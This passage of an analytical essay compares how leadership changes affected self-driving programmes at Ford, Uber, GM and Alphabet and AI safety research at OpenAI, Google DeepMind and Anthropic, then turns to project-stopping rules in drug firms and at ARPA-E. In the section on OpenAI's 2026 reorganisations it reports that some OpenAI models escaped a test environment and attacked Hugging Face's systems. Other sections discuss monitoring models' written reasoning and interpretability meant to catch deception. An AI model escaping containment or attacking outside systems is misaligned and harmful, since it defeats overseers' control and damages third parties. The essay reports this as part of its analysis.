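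Barra reversed her own strategy, which shows that a reversal doesn't always need a new leader, but she did it late. She may have waited 14 months after the accident because of escalation of commitment, or to give the new managers a fair chance to carry out their plan for returning to the road. By the time she decided, most of the people at Cruise who would have defended the original strategy had left, and she could justify the reversal by pointing to the accident and a stronger rival, neither of which she had faced when she made her promises.

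### Alphabet and Waymo

Waymo started as a Google "moonshot" in 2009 (Liedtke, 2026). Google co-founder Larry Page supported it for a decade, then handed control of Alphabet to Sundar Pichai, who already ran Google, in December 2019. Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, left in 2021, and Tekedra Mawakana and Dmitri Dolgov replaced him. Waymo continued despite losing both its sponsor and its chief executive within about 16 months.

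Page remained a director, however, and he and Sergey Brin kept a majority of Alphabet's votes, which gave them more power to protect Waymo than most former leaders who stay on a board. Pichai also says he likes Waymo, and he regularly presents it to investors as one of Alphabet's long-term bets. Outsiders can't tell how free Pichai would have been to close it.

Alphabet groups Waymo with its other long-shot businesses in its accounts, so Waymo's yearly losses aren't public, but its fundraising gives some idea of the scale. Waymo first took outside money in 2020, when it raised $2.25 billion. In February 2026 it raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion, according to Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026). Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) reported that Alphabet supplied $13 billion of that. This is more than GM spent on Cruise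 in nine years, but only about 7% of the $175 to $185 billion that Alphabet expected to invest in 2026 (Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*).

In October 2026 Waymo borrowed money for the first time. It sought $3 billion and got $5 billion, at an interest rate 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark (Dina 2026, *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*). It plans to expand its fleet from 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*).

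Waymo's paid rides grew from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week in March 2026, according to Oh in *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. Since then, growth has slowed or Waymo has stopped announcing it. In November the company was still reporting "more than half a million" rides a week, although Waymo (2025) had said it was on course for a million a week by the end of 2026.

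Waymo has had safety problems too. In May 2026 it stopped freeway rides after its cars drove into construction zones, and it recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles. It resumed them in late July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into another closed work zone, and the next day one tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. California banned Waymo from its freeways on 11 November (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its cities, but its cars still run on ordinary streets.

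### The four side by side

The table describes Ford, Uber and GM at the time each one stopped. Alphabet has not stopped, so its column covers the years when the others were deciding, as well as 2026.

| | Ford | Uber | GM | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Fields began it, Hackett kept it and Farley closed it in 2022 | Kalanick began it and Khosrowshahi sold it in 2020 | Barra bought it and ended it in 2024 | Page backed it and Pichai kept it |
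| Core business | Cars and trucks | Rides and food delivery | Cars and trucks | Search advertising and cloud computing |
| Cash | $32 billion, but no new investors for Argo | Losing money, with the unit's funds due to run out in 2021 | Spending $1.3 billion a year on Cruise | $13 billion for Waymo in a single round |
| Accident record | Ford gave no accident as a reason | A pedestrian's death in 2018 | A pedestrian dragged in 2023, and lost permits | Two freeway stops in 2026 |
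| Technical progress | Needed a breakthrough, in Field's view | Half a mile between problems, according to a manager | Paid driverless rides until October 2023 | Public driverless rides since 2020 |
| Rivals | Waymo and Cruise | Waymo | Waymo, in three cities and growing | Cruise until 2023, then Tesla and Amazon's Zoox |

### How much did the leaders matter?

A change of chief executive is a poor predictor of whether a company kept its self-driving programme. Ford, Uber and Alphabet all changed chief executives, but only Alphabet kept its programme. GM kept the same chief executive and still ended its programme. Even at Ford and Uber, the programmes did not end as soon as the chief executive left. Ford-backed Argo survived Mark Fields's departure, and Uber's unit lasted three years after Travis Kalanick's.

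Money and technical position explain the decisions better. The three companies that stopped were all behind Waymo, and all needed billions of dollars more. But Alphabet differs from the others in nearly every row of the table, so almost any explanation fits. It was the richest of the four, it started first, it had no car business to protect, and its founders controlled the votes. Four cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered.

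Amazon and Tesla provide a little more evidence. Amazon bought the robotaxi startup Zoox in 2020, changed its chief executive the next year and kept Zoox, even though Zoox was well behind Waymo. So a company can continue without being in the lead or keeping the chief executive who made the purchase. Tesla also continued, and it sells cars, so Ford's and GM's core business can't be the whole reason they stopped. The companies that continued, Alphabet, Amazon and Tesla, were all worth far more than Ford, GM and Uber, which stopped. When Barra ended Cruise's robotaxi work, GM was worth $57 billion and Tesla $1.3 trillion.

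Part of Tesla's value came from investors' faith in Elon Musk's promises about self-driving, while investors punished Uber for spending on the same goal. A leader who can persuade shareholders to wait can therefore create some of the wealth that seems to explain her patience, which makes it hard to separate the effect of leadership from the effect of money.

The accident record also depends partly on leadership. Cruise lost its permits largely because regulators believed it had withheld information, and managers decide how much to tell a regulator. If the table treats the accident as bad luck, it leaves out part of what Cruise's executives did. Khosrowshahi took charge of Uber seven months before the death in Arizona, but the programme he inherited had been rushed for years. In these cases the programme's managers probably affected its safety more than the parent company's chief executive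 did.

Leadership probably had little effect on whether Ford, Uber and GM eventually stopped, but more on when and how. Ford quit two years before GM. That gap was partly due to Cruise's better technology and probably also to Barra's attachment to Cruise. Khosrowshahi exchanged Uber's unit for a shareholding, while Farley wrote off Ford's investment. Another leader might have found a different way out, but Uber could not have kept spending $500 million a year without investors willing to fund it.

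### Did Waymo's success prove the others wrong?

Kalanick thinks Uber made a mistake. In March 2025 he said that "new management" had killed the project when it was behind only Waymo and "probably catching up", according to Contrary Research. He had left three years before the sale, so his view of the unit's position may date from 2017. The manager's email was written much closer to the decision. Two months before the sale, Waymo had opened its driverless service in Phoenix to the public, while Uber's car was reportedly struggling with simple routes.

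Waymo's success is some evidence that the cancellations were mistakes, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that in 2022 Ford needed to spend another $10 billion to finish Argo's work, and that a successful robotaxi business would have been worth $40 billion. Ford should have continued only if the chance of success was above 25%. Suppose Ford thought there was a 50% chance that anyone could make robotaxis work in time and, if someone could, a 30% chance that Argo would be among those who did. Argo's overall chance was then 15%, and continuing would have lost $4 billion on average.

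Waymo has since shown that robotaxis can work, which raises Argo's chance of success in the calculation to 30%. If the prize were still $40 billion, continuing would have had an expected gain of $2 billion, and Farley's decision would look like a mistake, although it was right given what he knew. But Waymo's lead also makes the prize smaller for companies that arrive later. If it halves the prize to $20 billion, continuing would have had an expected loss of $4 billion.

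This example understates the value of continuing because it assumes Ford had to commit the whole $10 billion at once. If the first $1 billion would have shown for certain whether Argo could succeed, spending it would have been worth more than $3 billion on average, even at the 15% chance. A fair judgement of Farley therefore depends on whether Argo had such a test. Field's belief that robotaxis needed a breakthrough suggests it didn't, since a company can't plan when a breakthrough will happen. Cruise had a better test, because its paid rides in San Francisco produced evidence about both the technology and the customers every day until the accident.

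A project's age is a poor guide here too. Argo was almost six when Ford closed it. Google's project, now Waymo, had no paying passengers at six either, so a rule ending programmes without revenue after six years would have closed it in 2015. But Google was ahead of everyone at the time, while Argo was trying to catch up with companies that already had passengers.

Waymo has done much more to resolve doubts about the technology than doubts about the market. By its own figures, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury over 127 million miles than human drivers would have had. Its costs are less encouraging. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that its cars in California drove 47.9% of their miles without a passenger in the third quarter of 2026, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Some of the empty driving may be preparation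 for new areas. Staff also had to help the cars remotely about four times for every 100 rides. Lawler's complaint in 2022 was about profit, which Waymo doesn't publish. He expected Ford to wait more than five years for a return, until the end of 2027 at least, so Waymo hasn't yet proved him wrong.

Uber's decision has held up fairly well. Its passengers in Austin and Atlanta can ride in Waymo's cars, according to Newcomer's *The Autonomous Vehicle Rollout*, without Uber having paid to develop them. Aurora's promise to launch on Uber's network has been less useful for carrying passengers, because Aurora went into trucks first. Uber now expects to commit $10 billion to putting its partners' self-driving cars on the road, and those partners have promised 120,000 vehicles, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Uber is cutting 3,300 jobs despite double-digit growth*. The $10 billion is four times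 what Uber reportedly spent on its own unit. Uber evidently never doubted that self-driving would matter. It may regret depending on Waymo, which also takes bookings through its own app and could stop sharing its cars.

GM's decision is the easiest to question. Cruise had shown that its cars could carry paying passengers, and Barra gave it up while Waymo's rides were growing tenfold. A 2026 funding round valued Waymo at more than twice what all of GM was worth when Barra made that decision, although Alphabet supplied most of the money and outsiders put in only about $3 billion. A surviving Cruise would not have been in Waymo's position, either. It had been off the road for more than a year, regulators distrusted it, and it would have needed far more than the $1 billion a year that GM saved by stopping. To judge Barra fairly, an outsider would need the results of the 2024 Houston tests and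 GM's estimate of what a relaunch would cost.

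## What happens to AI safety research when its sponsors leave?

Waymo provides half a million paid rides a week. Researchers trying to make advanced AI safe have no comparable results to show an impatient executive. Much of their work is on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. The longest-term part concerns systems more capable than the people supervising them. Nobody knows whether anyone can align such systems reliably, and researchers have mostly had to test their methods on weaker ones.

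Most of the benefit would also go to other people. If one company found a reliable way to control a very capable model, its rivals could copy it, and everyone would gain from the accidents it prevented. The earlier research idea had a 10% chance of being feasible and was worth testing because success would bring in $2 billion. If the company collected only a fifth of that, or $400 million, development after a passed test would bring in about $133 million on average, less than the $300 million it costs. A leader who counts only the company's share should therefore not run the test, while one who counts everyone's share should. Because the two agree about the science and the costs, a change of leader can end the programme without any new evidence.

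Safety work on current products is less likely to suffer when a sponsor leaves. Customers notice when a chatbot gives dangerous advice, so the company has a commercial reason to pay for testing and safeguards. Long-term work depends much more on a sponsor who cares about benefits the company won't profit from. At OpenAI, that sponsor was Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist.

### What OpenAI promised in July 2023

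On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Most of its existing alignment team joined, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a four-year goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people.

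The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use large amounts of compute to have it do most of the remaining research. To trust such a system, the team first needed a way to train it on tasks too hard for people to judge, probably with other AI systems helping to evaluate the answers. The team would then search the trained model automatically for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models and check whether its methods detected them.

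This programme was better defined than Watson Health. It had a deadline, and OpenAI said a solution would have to convince other machine-learning and safety researchers. In the announcement, OpenAI admitted that success was not guaranteed and said it also wanted to help make other companies' models safe. That aim was generous, but it gave anyone who later wanted to cut the budget an easy argument.

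The budget was the vaguest part of OpenAI's pledge, which promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that nobody told the team how to calculate this. A source familiar with the team's work listed several possible meanings. The table applies them to an invented company that had secured 100,000 processors by the day of the pledge.

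| Meaning of the pledge | Processors in year one | Processors in year four | Total over four years, in processor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| 5% every year | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 1% for three years, then the rest | 1,000 | 17,000 | 20,000 |

On the last reading, the company could give the team almost nothing for three years without breaking its promise. Even on the most generous reading, the company promised less than it seemed to, because the 20% applied only to compute secured by July 2023. If the invented company then grew as fast as OpenAI did over the next two years, its 20,000 processors would be about 1.2% of the total by the end of 2025.

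The announcement also promised the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence, which OpenAI expected many teams to work on, so the company could have counted processors that other groups used to put alignment methods into products. Counting all its safety work would have been hard to justify, because the announcement described the new team as an addition to existing work on models like ChatGPT. But the pledge set no yearly amounts and named nobody to check OpenAI's progress, so the team could not show that the company had fallen behind. A promise of a set number of processors each quarter would have been much easier to enforce.

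### How Superalignment lost its compute

In practice the team got its processors from OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reviewed every quarter. Kahn's sources agreed that this allocation was far below 20%. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute for new projects, but the sources said managers routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, helped make the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's questions.

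The team still published some research. In December 2023 it reported an experiment in which a much weaker model supervised GPT-4, as people might one day have to supervise a system smarter than themselves. GPT-4 learned to do better than its supervisor. One source told Kahn that the shortage of compute held back the more ambitious ideas.

By then Sutskever, the team's sponsor, had lost his influence for reasons that had little to do with alignment research. In November 2023 he voted with other directors to fire Sam Altman. Most of the staff rebelled, and Altman returned within days. Sutskever left the board and never came back to work, although he remained an employee until May 2024. Five sources told Kahn that the compute problems got worse after this. In their view, Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough political capital to win arguments over processors.

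Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. Both accounts could be right if managers refused many requests before November and more afterwards. OpenAI was also busy with its products in the months after November, so other research teams may have lost compute too. OpenAI hasn't published how many requests it refused from each team before and after November, which would do much to separate the effect of losing a sponsor from that of a general shortage.

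Sutskever and Leike both resigned in mid-May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

OpenAI said it had begun merging the team into its other research groups "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). If so, the reorganisation began before the leaders resigned, and may have been a reason for their leaving rather than a result of it. The important loss probably came in November, when Sutskever lost his influence, although the team kept its name, its goal and one of its two leaders for six more months.

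People who left OpenAI had a strong reason to keep quiet about this. Their exit agreements barred them from criticising the company and let it take back shares they had already earned. Altman said he hadn't known about the clause on shares, OpenAI had never enforced it, and the company would fix it. Leike spoke publicly, but most of Kahn's evidence came from anonymous sources.

### Where the people and the work went

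Leike joined Anthropic later that month to continue the same line of research. Sutskever founded a startup, Safe Superintelligence, in June. John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, took over the alignment work, then left for Anthropic in August. Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, that the number of staff working on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 in a few months. Kokotajlo knew many of these people, but he wasn't a neutral source, because he had quit after losing trust in the company's leaders.

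When OpenAI reorganised the staff who stayed, it redirected their research more than it cancelled it. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they wanted close testing of models under development, and put much less weight on theoretical work about future ones. That is a reasonable view of how to make progress, and many safety researchers hold some version of it. But adopting it turned a four-year programme about superintelligence into work with a horizon closer to the next release.

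Alignment research did continue at OpenAI. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 2026 letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, mentions work there on whether people can detect a model's bad intentions by reading its written reasoning. Some of this work investigated why the reasoning of the company's Astra models had become harder to monitor. This is serious safety research on models that OpenAI sells.

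OpenAI has also started paying outsiders for less immediate work. In February 2026 it gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK government's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that outside teams are well placed to explore theoretical ideas that don't fit any one company's plans, and that AI companies should do the work that needs their best models and a lot of compute. The projects typically get between £50,000 and £1 million, which is enough to fund a mathematician but not experiments on the scale Superalignment planned, which by OpenAI's reasoning should be done inside the company.

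### The end of Mission Alignment

Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere. Altman had announced the team in September 2024, the day Murati said she was leaving. Joshua Achiam, who led the team, became the company's "chief futurist", with the job of studying how AI will change the world.

Reporters disagreed about the purpose of the mission alignment team that OpenAI disbanded. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, called it the company's internal unit for alignment and quoted an OpenAI research blog and a job advertisement about making models follow human intent. Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left* called it the apparent successor to Superalignment. But OpenAI described the team as "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand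 its mission, according to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*. Platformer described the team's purpose in similar terms.

OpenAI's description is probably more accurate. In July 2026, five months after the team closed, the company still had a head of alignment, Mia Glaese. The blog and the advertisement that Ropek quoted were most likely about her researchers. Closing Mission Alignment therefore probably ended little or no technical research, and calling it a second Superalignment overstates the loss.

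An OpenAI spokesperson told Ropek that this was a routine reorganisation and that the staff were doing similar work in their new jobs, but couldn't say where in the company they were. That's surprising for a group of only six or seven people. If their job was to remind colleagues of the company's mission, they may find it hard to do from inside a product team with its own deadlines. Achiam resigned in July, after nine years at OpenAI.

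### The reorganisations of summer 2026

OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left that same week. In a memo seen by Wired reporter Zeff, chief research officer Mark Chen put the safety teams under Glaese as vice-president of research and safety. Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them sooner, which made safety work harder to coordinate. As in 2024, the departure followed the reorganisation. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, notes that this was the second time the company had placed its safety staff under a research leader.

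In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether new models could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI denied it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) gives both accounts, which agree that senior staff handle biological and cyber risks separately. OpenAI says these staff all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain, and still count as one team. Nobody appears to have lost a job. It is unclear whether anyone below Jain still looks at all of a model's risks together.

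The timing drew attention because some of OpenAI's models had recently escaped a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An incident like that makes safety work more valuable to OpenAI, so the merger can't simply have been a way to spend less on safety. Chen's explanation, that faster releases need closer coordination, fits the facts at least as well. It also implies that safety staff have less time for questions unrelated to the next release.

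### Google DeepMind's researchers change their own method

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a large change of direction in 2025 under the same leader. Interpretability researchers study a model's inner workings, partly in the hope of catching one that is deceiving people. Neurons, the basic units of a neural network, have long been hard to interpret because a single neuron often seems to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that describes a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers hoped that each feature would stand for one concept a person could understand.

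The team had put a lot of work into this method, and in 2024 it released hundreds of sparse autoencoders for Google's open Gemma 2 models so that other researchers could use them. It then tested whether the features helped with the practical task of detecting harmful requests from users, including requests worded unlike the training examples. A linear probe, a very simple classifier that works directly on the model's internal activity and takes little compute, did better, and the gap was clear on unfamiliar requests. In March 2025 the team published the result and said it would put less effort into basic research on sparse autoencoders, while keeping them as one tool among several. By the end of the year it was choosing its research mainly by whether it helped with concrete safety problems, instead of aiming for a complete explanation of how a model works.

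The people who gave up this method were the ones who had chosen it, led throughout by Neel Nanda, even though the theories about reputation predict that they would resist. A researcher can gain standing from a good negative result, whereas a chief executive seldom gets credit for closing a favourite project. The test also took few resources, and there was a rival method to compare against. The team kept its people and its goal, so its members lost much less by giving up the method than Superalignment's members lost when their team ended.

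All this happened before the change of leadership at DeepMind in August 2026, so it doesn't show how the team would fare under a less sympathetic boss. Poor results on one kind of task also don't show that sparse autoencoders are useless, and researchers elsewhere, including at Anthropic, kept working on them.

### Anthropic goes back to neurons

Anthropic's interpretability research has had the same sponsors since the company was founded in 2021. Chris Olah, one of the founders, had studied individual neurons in image-recognition models at OpenAI before he and several colleagues left to start Anthropic. In a sense, this programme also survived a change of leadership, by moving to a new company with its sponsor.

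At Anthropic, Olah's team argued that neurons mix unrelated concepts, and in 2023 it used sparse autoencoders to separate those concepts in a tiny language model. The next year it extracted millions of features from one of the company's commercial models. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. The finding reopens a question the team's earlier work had seemed to settle, and it makes individual neurons worth studying again.

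Anthropic's researchers could return to an older approach because nobody had closed the programme in the meantime. A programme under pressure for quick results could hardly have done the same, because it would have had to defend its main method at each review or drop the subject when the method disappointed.

A sceptic could read the same history as escalation of commitment, in which a founder's favourite subject keeps its funding while the method changes, and each new method delays judgment of the whole programme. One reason to doubt this is that in 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly set a target for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. "Most" and "reliably" are open to interpretation, but the date is close, and a clear failure would be hard to explain away.

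Anthropic also gets more from this research than most companies would, because it has built its reputation on safety, which helps it recruit. Its share of the benefit is probably larger than the fifth in the earlier example. The founders' commitment and the company's commercial interest are both reasons to fund the research, and it's hard to know which matters more while the founders are still in charge.

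### Separate teams or safety everywhere

After Superalignment closed, critics told Axios that a dedicated team is the best way to get safety work the resources it needs and a place in important decisions. OpenAI, Google and Meta have argued instead that safety is stronger when people throughout the company work on it. Some safety experts gave this argument some support, telling The Information that isolating Superalignment may have been a problem all along, partly because it set the team's members against everyone else. A separate team that sees a model only when it is finished can do little except ask for a delay, and Chen said that integrating safety work with model development gives it an earlier and more direct role in launch decisions.

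Superalignment's history supports neither side very well. It was a separate team with a famous leader and a public promise of compute, and it still didn't get what it was promised. But outsiders learned this only because its members had a team budget to compare with the pledge. If OpenAI had spread the same 25 people across the company from the beginning, nobody could have said whether their work had received 20% of the compute, 2% or none. Mission Alignment's former members are in roughly that position now.

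The effect depends on the kind of work. Testing a model for dangerous abilities benefits from being done close to the people who build it, and a company that won't release an untested model has to keep funding the tests. Research on systems that don't exist yet isn't required for any release. Inside a product group, it competes with problems that customers have already noticed, and a sensible manager will usually put those first. Spreading safety staff through the company is therefore likely to strengthen near-term work and weaken long-term work, even if every manager involved cares about safety.

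The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic show that a dedicated team needn't be isolated. Both teams worked on their own company's models, and DeepMind's team chose a practical task to test its methods. Each had its own staff and a leader who decided what to study next. The Superalignment team did too, but it needed much more compute, and after November 2023 it had nobody senior enough to get it.

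Staff who work across a whole company also depend on colleagues knowing what they may say and to whom. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company accused them of a pattern of misconduct, including clear violations of its rules on handling information, but gave no details. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, an outside group auditing the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI did not connect the firings to METR. Wang said the company's reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked.

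Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the arrangement described in the letter from Korbak and colleagues would be fragile either way. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable, and believed that senior people at OpenAI supported this. Korbak was dealing with METR while OpenAI was still writing its policies for such an investigation. Both relied on an understanding with their superiors, much as Superalignment had relied on a loosely worded pledge. In the letter, Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

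## What makes a programme less dependent on one leader?

A new leader can quickly end an informal understanding like the one the fired OpenAI researchers relied on. To prevent this, a company can settle in advance who may stop a programme, what evidence they need, and what resources the programme gets until that decision. Drug companies and American government agencies have tried such arrangements long enough to show how they work and how they fail.

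### Stopping rules, and rewards for ending projects

A stopping rule sets in advance the result, date or budget at which a programme ends or faces a review. It holds the sponsor to a target and gives the programme some protection against a new leader who simply dislikes the work, because she has to explain why she is ending something that met its conditions.

Drug companies set a measure of success for every clinical trial, yet poor projects survive. *Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?* (Peck, Lendrem and colleagues, 2015) argues that the real obstacles are behavioural and organisational rather than technical. In *Accepting R&D Failure*, published in The Medicine Maker, Dennis Lendrem described a 1990 meeting he attended about whether to ask regulators for permission to test a drug in people. The data did not look great, but some colleagues opposed another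 toxicity study because it would take time and might produce more bad results. The company also had a yearly quota of these applications to regulators to fill.

Peck and colleagues propose a seven-step remedy, which ipsvirus (2015) reposted on a Chinese virology forum in *终止新药研发项目为何如此困难?*. They advise companies to drop quotas like that one, or at least tie them to quality, and to reward good decisions rather than good outcomes. Rewarding good decisions is hard because nobody sees what would have happened to a cancelled project. A company could ask teams to write down each project's chance of passing its next test, then check whether about a fifth of the projects given a 20% chance pass. This check needs many projects, so it would work for OpenAI, which has about 300, but not for a lab with five.

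Lendrem also blames the industry's efforts to work faster. By 2010 companies had halved the time a successful drug took, partly by doing tasks in parallel, which made each failure more expensive. For the research idea with a 10% chance, testing before development was worth $69 million on average. If the company instead starts the $300 million development at the same time as the test and gets the result halfway through, it loses about $40 million on average, even if it always stops after a failed test.

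AstraZeneca has the best-known figures on ending projects early. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) reviewed the company's projects from 2005 to 2010 and identified five things a project must get right: the target, the tissue, the patient, the safety and the commercial potential. The research head, Mene Pangalos, said in Bloomberg's *Big Pharma Grants License to Kill Drug Programs as Costs Surge* that he shut about half the projects in the pipeline after joining. About 4% of the company's candidate drugs had been getting through all their clinical tests, compared with 19% for 2012 to 2016.

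Some of that rise would probably have happened anyway, because AstraZeneca began the overhaul after an unusually bad run. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) points out that the data cover well-established targets, so they don't show whether the method works for novel biology. Pangalos also found partners for projects that looked doubtful, which could raise the company's own success rate without improving any drug.

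A company can even raise its success rate while making worse decisions. Suppose it makes the test in the earlier example harsher, so that only 60% of feasible ideas pass instead of 90%, and 10% of infeasible ones instead of 20%. Then 40% of the ideas it develops are feasible, up from a third. But testing is worth only $45 million instead of $69 million, because the company rejects 40 of every 100 feasible ideas instead of 10. Pangalos said AstraZeneca's improvement would be "a blip" unless the company could keep it up for another five or ten years.

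When the British drug company GSK changed its research chief, it kept its way of deciding which projects to end but not its choice of subject. Hal Barron, who took over its research in 2018, told a conference, "If you reward progression, you will get progression." By July 2018 the company had cut or handed to others 65 drug programmes in about a year and a half. Tony Wood succeeded Barron in August 2022. In a Reuters interview carried by BusinessLive (2023), Wood said GSK now encouraged its scientists to end failing projects months earlier, a practice he had helped Barron introduce. But he moved the company away from cancer, which Barron had tried to rebuild with deals that included a $5.1 billion acquisition. Several cancer drugs had done badly in trials by then, so the move did not reflect only Wood's own preference.

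GSK had aimed to double its success rate, according to PMLive's *Hal Barron touts new drive to improve GSK's research output*. Wood instead pointed to the share of drugs in development that had genetic evidence behind them, which had risen from 20% in 2017 to about 70%. The company's research found that such drugs were nearly twice as likely to get from trials to market. If that is right, and nothing else changed, the average success rate should rise by about 42%, well short of doubling. An analyst at the bank UBS told Reuters that Wood's claims were hard to evaluate.

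The commentary that ipsvirus reposted alongside the plan disputes the whole approach, arguing that stopping after early failures would have ended some of the most successful drugs in history. The first animal model for statins showed no effect, Prozac failed its first mid-stage trial, and the first drug of the type now used against stomach acid was too toxic. The commentary compares picking winners early to predicting Olympic results from a school sports day. These cases show that a single early test shouldn't always be final, but not how many useless drugs companies would have had to keep funding to save these few.

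Google's self-driving project developed at X, Alphabet's research lab. X's head, Astro Teller, said in a 2016 TED talk that the lab had promoted people for ending their projects and given bonuses to everyone on their teams. Staff can accept this more easily at X than at a startup, because X has other projects for them to join. But this is Teller's account, and we can't tell from it whether X ended a project that would have worked.

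Somebody also has to apply the rule. Guenzel and Liu's study of drug trials suggests that people find it easier to stop a programme they did not start. But they can also stop it too early, because they get its processors if it ends and little credit if it succeeds. A lab head could reduce that risk by choosing reviewers whose own teams won't receive the programme's resources.

### Managers who leave on a schedule

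Every few years, ARPA-E, the US Energy Department's agency for high-risk energy research, replaces the people who judge its projects. By law, its programme directors serve renewable three-year terms and must recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations. According to Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018) in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, a director typically arrives from a university or a company, spends up to 18 months designing a programme, and divides perhaps $30 million among ten teams. She will return to another career whatever happens to the projects, so she has less reason to protect them than a manager whose promotion depends on them.

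Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney studied ARPA-E's internal records, and most of the figures here come from their early work for the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). The agency ended 25 of 440 projects early, or about 6%. Only 234 projects had been completed by the end of 2015, according to the same report, so the rate among finished projects could be nearer 11%. Directors used their power to extend projects far more than their power to end them. On average, a project received an extra half-year and an extra $0.2 million on an award of $2.3 million.

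Every quarter, directors rate each project green, yellow or red. Red means the project has missed a major milestone and may not recover. After a red quarter, 66% of projects were red again the next quarter, 29% improved to yellow and 5% to green. Some projects finished despite several red quarters in a row. A rule that ended every project after two red quarters would have stopped these, so the agency leaves the decision to the director's judgement.

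Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, found that directors often changed projects, especially their timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects whose time or money they cut were less likely to produce early results than others that ended up about the same size. The directors may have cut weaker projects, or the cuts may have caused part of the difference.

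This freedom to stop may also let the agency start riskier work. Ranking proposals by reviewers' scores would have excluded about half the projects that ARPA-E funded. In a separate paper, Goldstein and Kearney found that directors tended to choose proposals on which experts disagreed, without a significant loss in short-term performance.

About 70% of projects changed programme director at least once, and changing director was not significantly related to whether the agency ended a project early or how it rated the project at the end. Projects that changed director were more likely to file a patent application, but this may be because projects that ran past their planned end had more time both to change director and to file.

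This is encouraging but weak evidence, because so few projects ended early. If handovers made no difference, seven or eight of the 25 early endings would have come from projects that kept one director, and a few more or fewer would be hard to tell from luck. ARPA-E also sets aside a project's full funding at the start, so a new director doesn't have to find money each year for inherited projects. This upfront funding may protect projects more than the rotation does.

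Nor does rotation protect anyone from the person at the top. At DARPA, the defence agency on which ARPA-E is modelled, managers also serve short terms. In the 1960s and 1990s it mostly bet on good people. Tony Tether, its director from 2001, relied more on milestones that ended a project if the team missed them. Azoulay and colleagues report that funding for university researchers fell by half in that period while the total stayed constant. (All four of them had worked on the National Academies' review, so they are not independent of it.)

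Political leaders have also disrupted ARPA-E. In May 2017 a new administration began checking the Energy Department's awards against its priorities. GAO, the US government's audit office, found that the review delayed ARPA-E projects and made it hard for teams to staff them.

The model suits work with measurable goals, such as a battery that costs $100 for each kilowatt-hour it stores. Azoulay and colleagues think it suits basic research poorly, because nobody can set a milestone for understanding the brain. The model would suit the electrolyte programme, which aims to reduce an error rate. But a five-year programme would have at least two managers, and the second would need the first one's notes on why each target had seemed reasonable.

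### Protected budgets

To avoid the gaps in OpenAI's Superalignment pledge, a promise of resources needs a schedule, a clear measure of what counts and somebody to enforce it, as well as an amount. A clause for the electrolyte programme could supply all of these:

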